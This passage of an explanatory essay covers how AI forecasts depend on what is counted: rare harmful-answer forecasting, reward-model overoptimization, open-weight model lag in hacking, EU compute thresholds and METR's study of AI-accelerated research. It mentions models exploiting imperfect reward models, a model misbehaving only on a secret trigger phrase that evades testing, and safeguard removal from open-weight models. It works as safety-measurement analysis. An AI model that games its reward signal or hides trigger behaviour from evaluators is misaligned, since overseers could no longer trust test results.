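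Their WikiText measurements imply another bend. The link between tokens weakens with distance at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate because their networks' horizons lay within that range. If the theory is right, the data exponent should change once there is enough text to push the horizon past about 32 tokens, but the horizons in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. They consider it an open question whether the theory applies to models trained on trillions of tokens that can read passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

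A developer can investigate part of that question without training a larger model. With a β of 0.88, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much text, so the developer can estimate how much text the horizon needs to reach a given distance. Counting token pairs in the planned training text would then show whether β changes before that distance. A change would be a reason to distrust the fitted exponent beyond that amount of text. A constant β would be less conclusive, because γ could also change and the network might not learn quickly enough within the longer horizon.

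## Which safety forecasts depend on what is counted?

Developers and governments extrapolate to judge danger as well as performance. They estimate how often a released model will do harm, when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best, which models need legal oversight, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each estimate depends on what is counted, and a poor choice can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

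### Harmful answers among a billion queries

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in 10 million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If users send it a billion queries a day, it gives about 100 dangerous answers daily. The developer would need to test about 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

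A test with no failures is also compatible with much higher failure rates. With 95% confidence, no failures in 100,000 queries rules out only rates above about 1 in 33,000. At a billion queries a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from each test query. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and then a dangerous answer. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion usually get the same result on a pass-or-fail test, although the first is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

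Their forecast has four steps.

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a least-squares line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
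4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the highest score to expect among n queries.

The straight line amounts to a power law, in which K and c are constants:

−ln p of the riskiest query = K × n^(−c)

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three.

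In the invented example below, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |

If each test query were asked once, almost certainly none would produce a dangerous answer. But the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one query that would produce a dangerous answer about one in every seven times it was asked.

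Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

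They also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which did worse. Its average error was 2.4, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A curve fitted to every query mostly describes ordinary queries, much as a fit that gives every Brazilian municipality equal weight mostly describes small towns. This parallel is an inference, but in both cases, giving more weight to the highest scores or the largest municipalities improves the fit for them.

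A developer might want to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest query, the share of queries above some danger level, or the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each query once. This last chance can be high even if no single query is risky. Ten million queries that each have a 1 in 10 million chance of failure give a 63% chance of at least one failure. For this combined risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

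The method's forecasts can be too high or too low when it extrapolates far. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three factors of ten, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones takes six factors of ten. In one application, their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Forecasts could also be too low, because they drew test and deployment queries from the same source, while real attackers adapt to the model. The method also depends on the test containing near misses. If a model misbehaved only on seeing a secret phrase, the ten highest scores in a test without that phrase would give no warning.

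Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the method after release. They would track the highest elicitation probability so far and update the forecast as real queries arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and reduce the mismatch between test and real queries, though users would already have access to the model.

### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Developers sometimes select extreme values on purpose. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers to a question and keeps the one that gets the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because those predictions are imperfect, the highest-scoring answer out of thousands may be one whose score is much too high.

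Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked its answers with the larger one.

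They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and its original answers. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n−1)/n. The improvement in true quality followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

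Reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here α and β are fitted constants, not the exponents of the Chinchilla form. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, quality peaks at about 43 answers per question, and by 100,000 answers about nine tenths of the gain at the peak has disappeared. A developer who tried no more than 10 answers would see only improvement.

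A law that bends can still be extrapolated if its formula includes the bend. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models also allowed more optimisation before quality fell. But reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its original answers than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so a safe distance found with one method can't be applied to the other.

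Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same problem when they trained language models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality fell in a similar way, sometimes before training had gone through the data once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling by combining several reward models and marking down answers whose scores varied between them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models helps less when they all make the same mistakes. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a more cautious way to select answers and proved, under stated assumptions, that more samples do not make its results worse.

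A rising reward score is weak evidence that a model is getting safer. A fall in quality under one reward model is equally weak evidence that further training must fail, because a better reward model can change the point at which quality peaks.

### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it without the developer's controls. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models therefore indicates how long governments and software companies have to prepare for a new ability. One widely cited estimate put the lag at about three months in December 2026. Another, from October, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

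The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a general index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. For each open model, Raschka measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The lag was 64 days when the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro released its weights on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

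The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It concerns a different model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and appeared before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. Because the two estimates differ in date, model and index as well as in the kind of ability, the difference between them can't be attributed to cybersecurity alone.

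A December evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) removes one of these differences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi's weights became public. The same open model therefore lagged by about five months in hacking, compared with about two months on the general index at release. The tests still differ, but this is better evidence that open models lag further behind in cybersecurity.

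AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a similar range in July. It found that two earlier open models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
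| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The gap between open and closed models also depends on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points would take about seven months at that rate. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps. Counting back to the first closed model that matched or beat an open model's score gives a short lag when the closed model beat it by a wide margin.

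Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data, but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The private tests may also measure different abilities, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

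A government that applied the general lag to cybersecurity would expect dangerous tools too soon. One that relied on a seven-month lag could be unprepared for a model that arrives after five months. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. These differences matter little for planning a year ahead, because every estimate is under a year.

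Even an accurate estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier does not measure their safety. AISI found that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which it turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

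### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators need a way to identify risky models before anyone has tested them fully. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses training compute. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission says these risks include threats to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks.

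A lower threshold, 10^23 operations, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how to count compute. A provider can estimate the total from the chips it used and how long they ran, or from the network's design and the amount of training data. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

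Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data can put a model over the threshold. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. If another model with 400 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per active parameter per token, that would add 4 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, which is over it.

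A separate rule applies to modified models. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for another general-purpose model. For a model with systemic risk that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 if the company knows that figure, but only a sixth of that if it can neither find nor estimate it.

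Read on its own, the rule would let three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute without any of them becoming the provider. Some of the most consequential changes, such as removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, also take far less than a third of the model's training compute.

Models under the legal compute threshold can still be highly capable, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^23 in two years. The estimated rate is very uncertain, so the threshold could become outdated quickly or slowly.

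The same compute can also produce very different models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 operations can train a model with about 290 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that by August 2025 recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter. At that ratio, 400 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a model with about 65 billion parameters, which is cheaper to run. Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A model with 30 billion parameters, about the size such a card can hold in compressed form, would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Training compute also excludes the extra operations a model uses when it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

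The threshold can also cause false alarms. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data required several times as much compute as Chinchilla's to reach the same loss. A model trained by Chinchilla's rule could therefore take 4 × 10^24 operations, while one with the same loss trained by Kaplan's rule took 1.5 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply only to the second.

The best defence of the threshold is that a developer knows the compute budget before training starts, before there is a finished model to test. PPC Land reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The threshold also creates only a presumption. Paul, Weiss explains that the Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as parameter count, data set size and the kinds of input and output.

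That safeguard works only if someone notices the model. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by reference to those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model one year behind them might not qualify, even if it could do something that alarmed regulators a year earlier. A compute threshold stays fixed as models improve, but it doesn't track any particular ability, so regulators who care about hacking or biological weapons need to test for those abilities as well as count compute.

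### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, progress could speed up and leave less time for safety work. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

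The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests two explanations: the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error in the starting point.

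The choice of models matters within Anthropic too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos class of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data well. Unlike a steeper slope, a one-time jump adds nothing to next year's growth.

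The ratio also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If points in the newest range represented 30% less progress, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers speed up.

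A task is well specified when someone can state in advance what counts as success, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a poorly specified task, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Reinforcement learning works less well on such tasks for the same reason. In METR's later tests, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that progress on well-specified tasks can't be used to measure progress on research as a whole.

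Anthropic has published other measures, which give quite different impressions.

| What Anthropic or METR counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in index scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Rise in index scores, all developers' models | 1.4 times the earlier rate |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Code contributed per engineer each day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level |
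| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |

The two figures on code, which come from Anthropic's October securities filing, measure activity rather than progress. If half of the time in a research project goes to coding and the rest to choosing experiments and waiting for results, making the coding 45 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the project's speed.

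Kwa, a researcher at METR, is more optimistic, arguing that under standard economic assumptions, the growth in Anthropic's code output implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One difficulty is that people write more code when it takes less effort. A survey by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. AI can greatly speed up tasks that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing, which inflates a measure of speed but adds little value.

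The 26% figure, which Anthropic published in September, measures research more directly, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February. If Claude's 26% took no human time and the rest went on as before, staff would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. METR's faster trend starts in October 2025, before Claude led much of the work, so projects led by Claude can't explain most of it. AI help with projects that people led, and causes unrelated to AI, are more likely explanations for the early part.

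Direct experiments have their own bias, in this case towards underestimating the effect. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who took part probably gain less from AI than those who declined. METR therefore considers its data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

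METR criticised Anthropic for being too reassuring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked possible substantial acceleration before full automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

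An alarming forecast can go wrong by treating faster progress as evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR's comparison of two periods can show that progress sped up, but not how its rate will change next. Mowshowitz's better argument is that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though the relevant analysis is redacted.

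On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.
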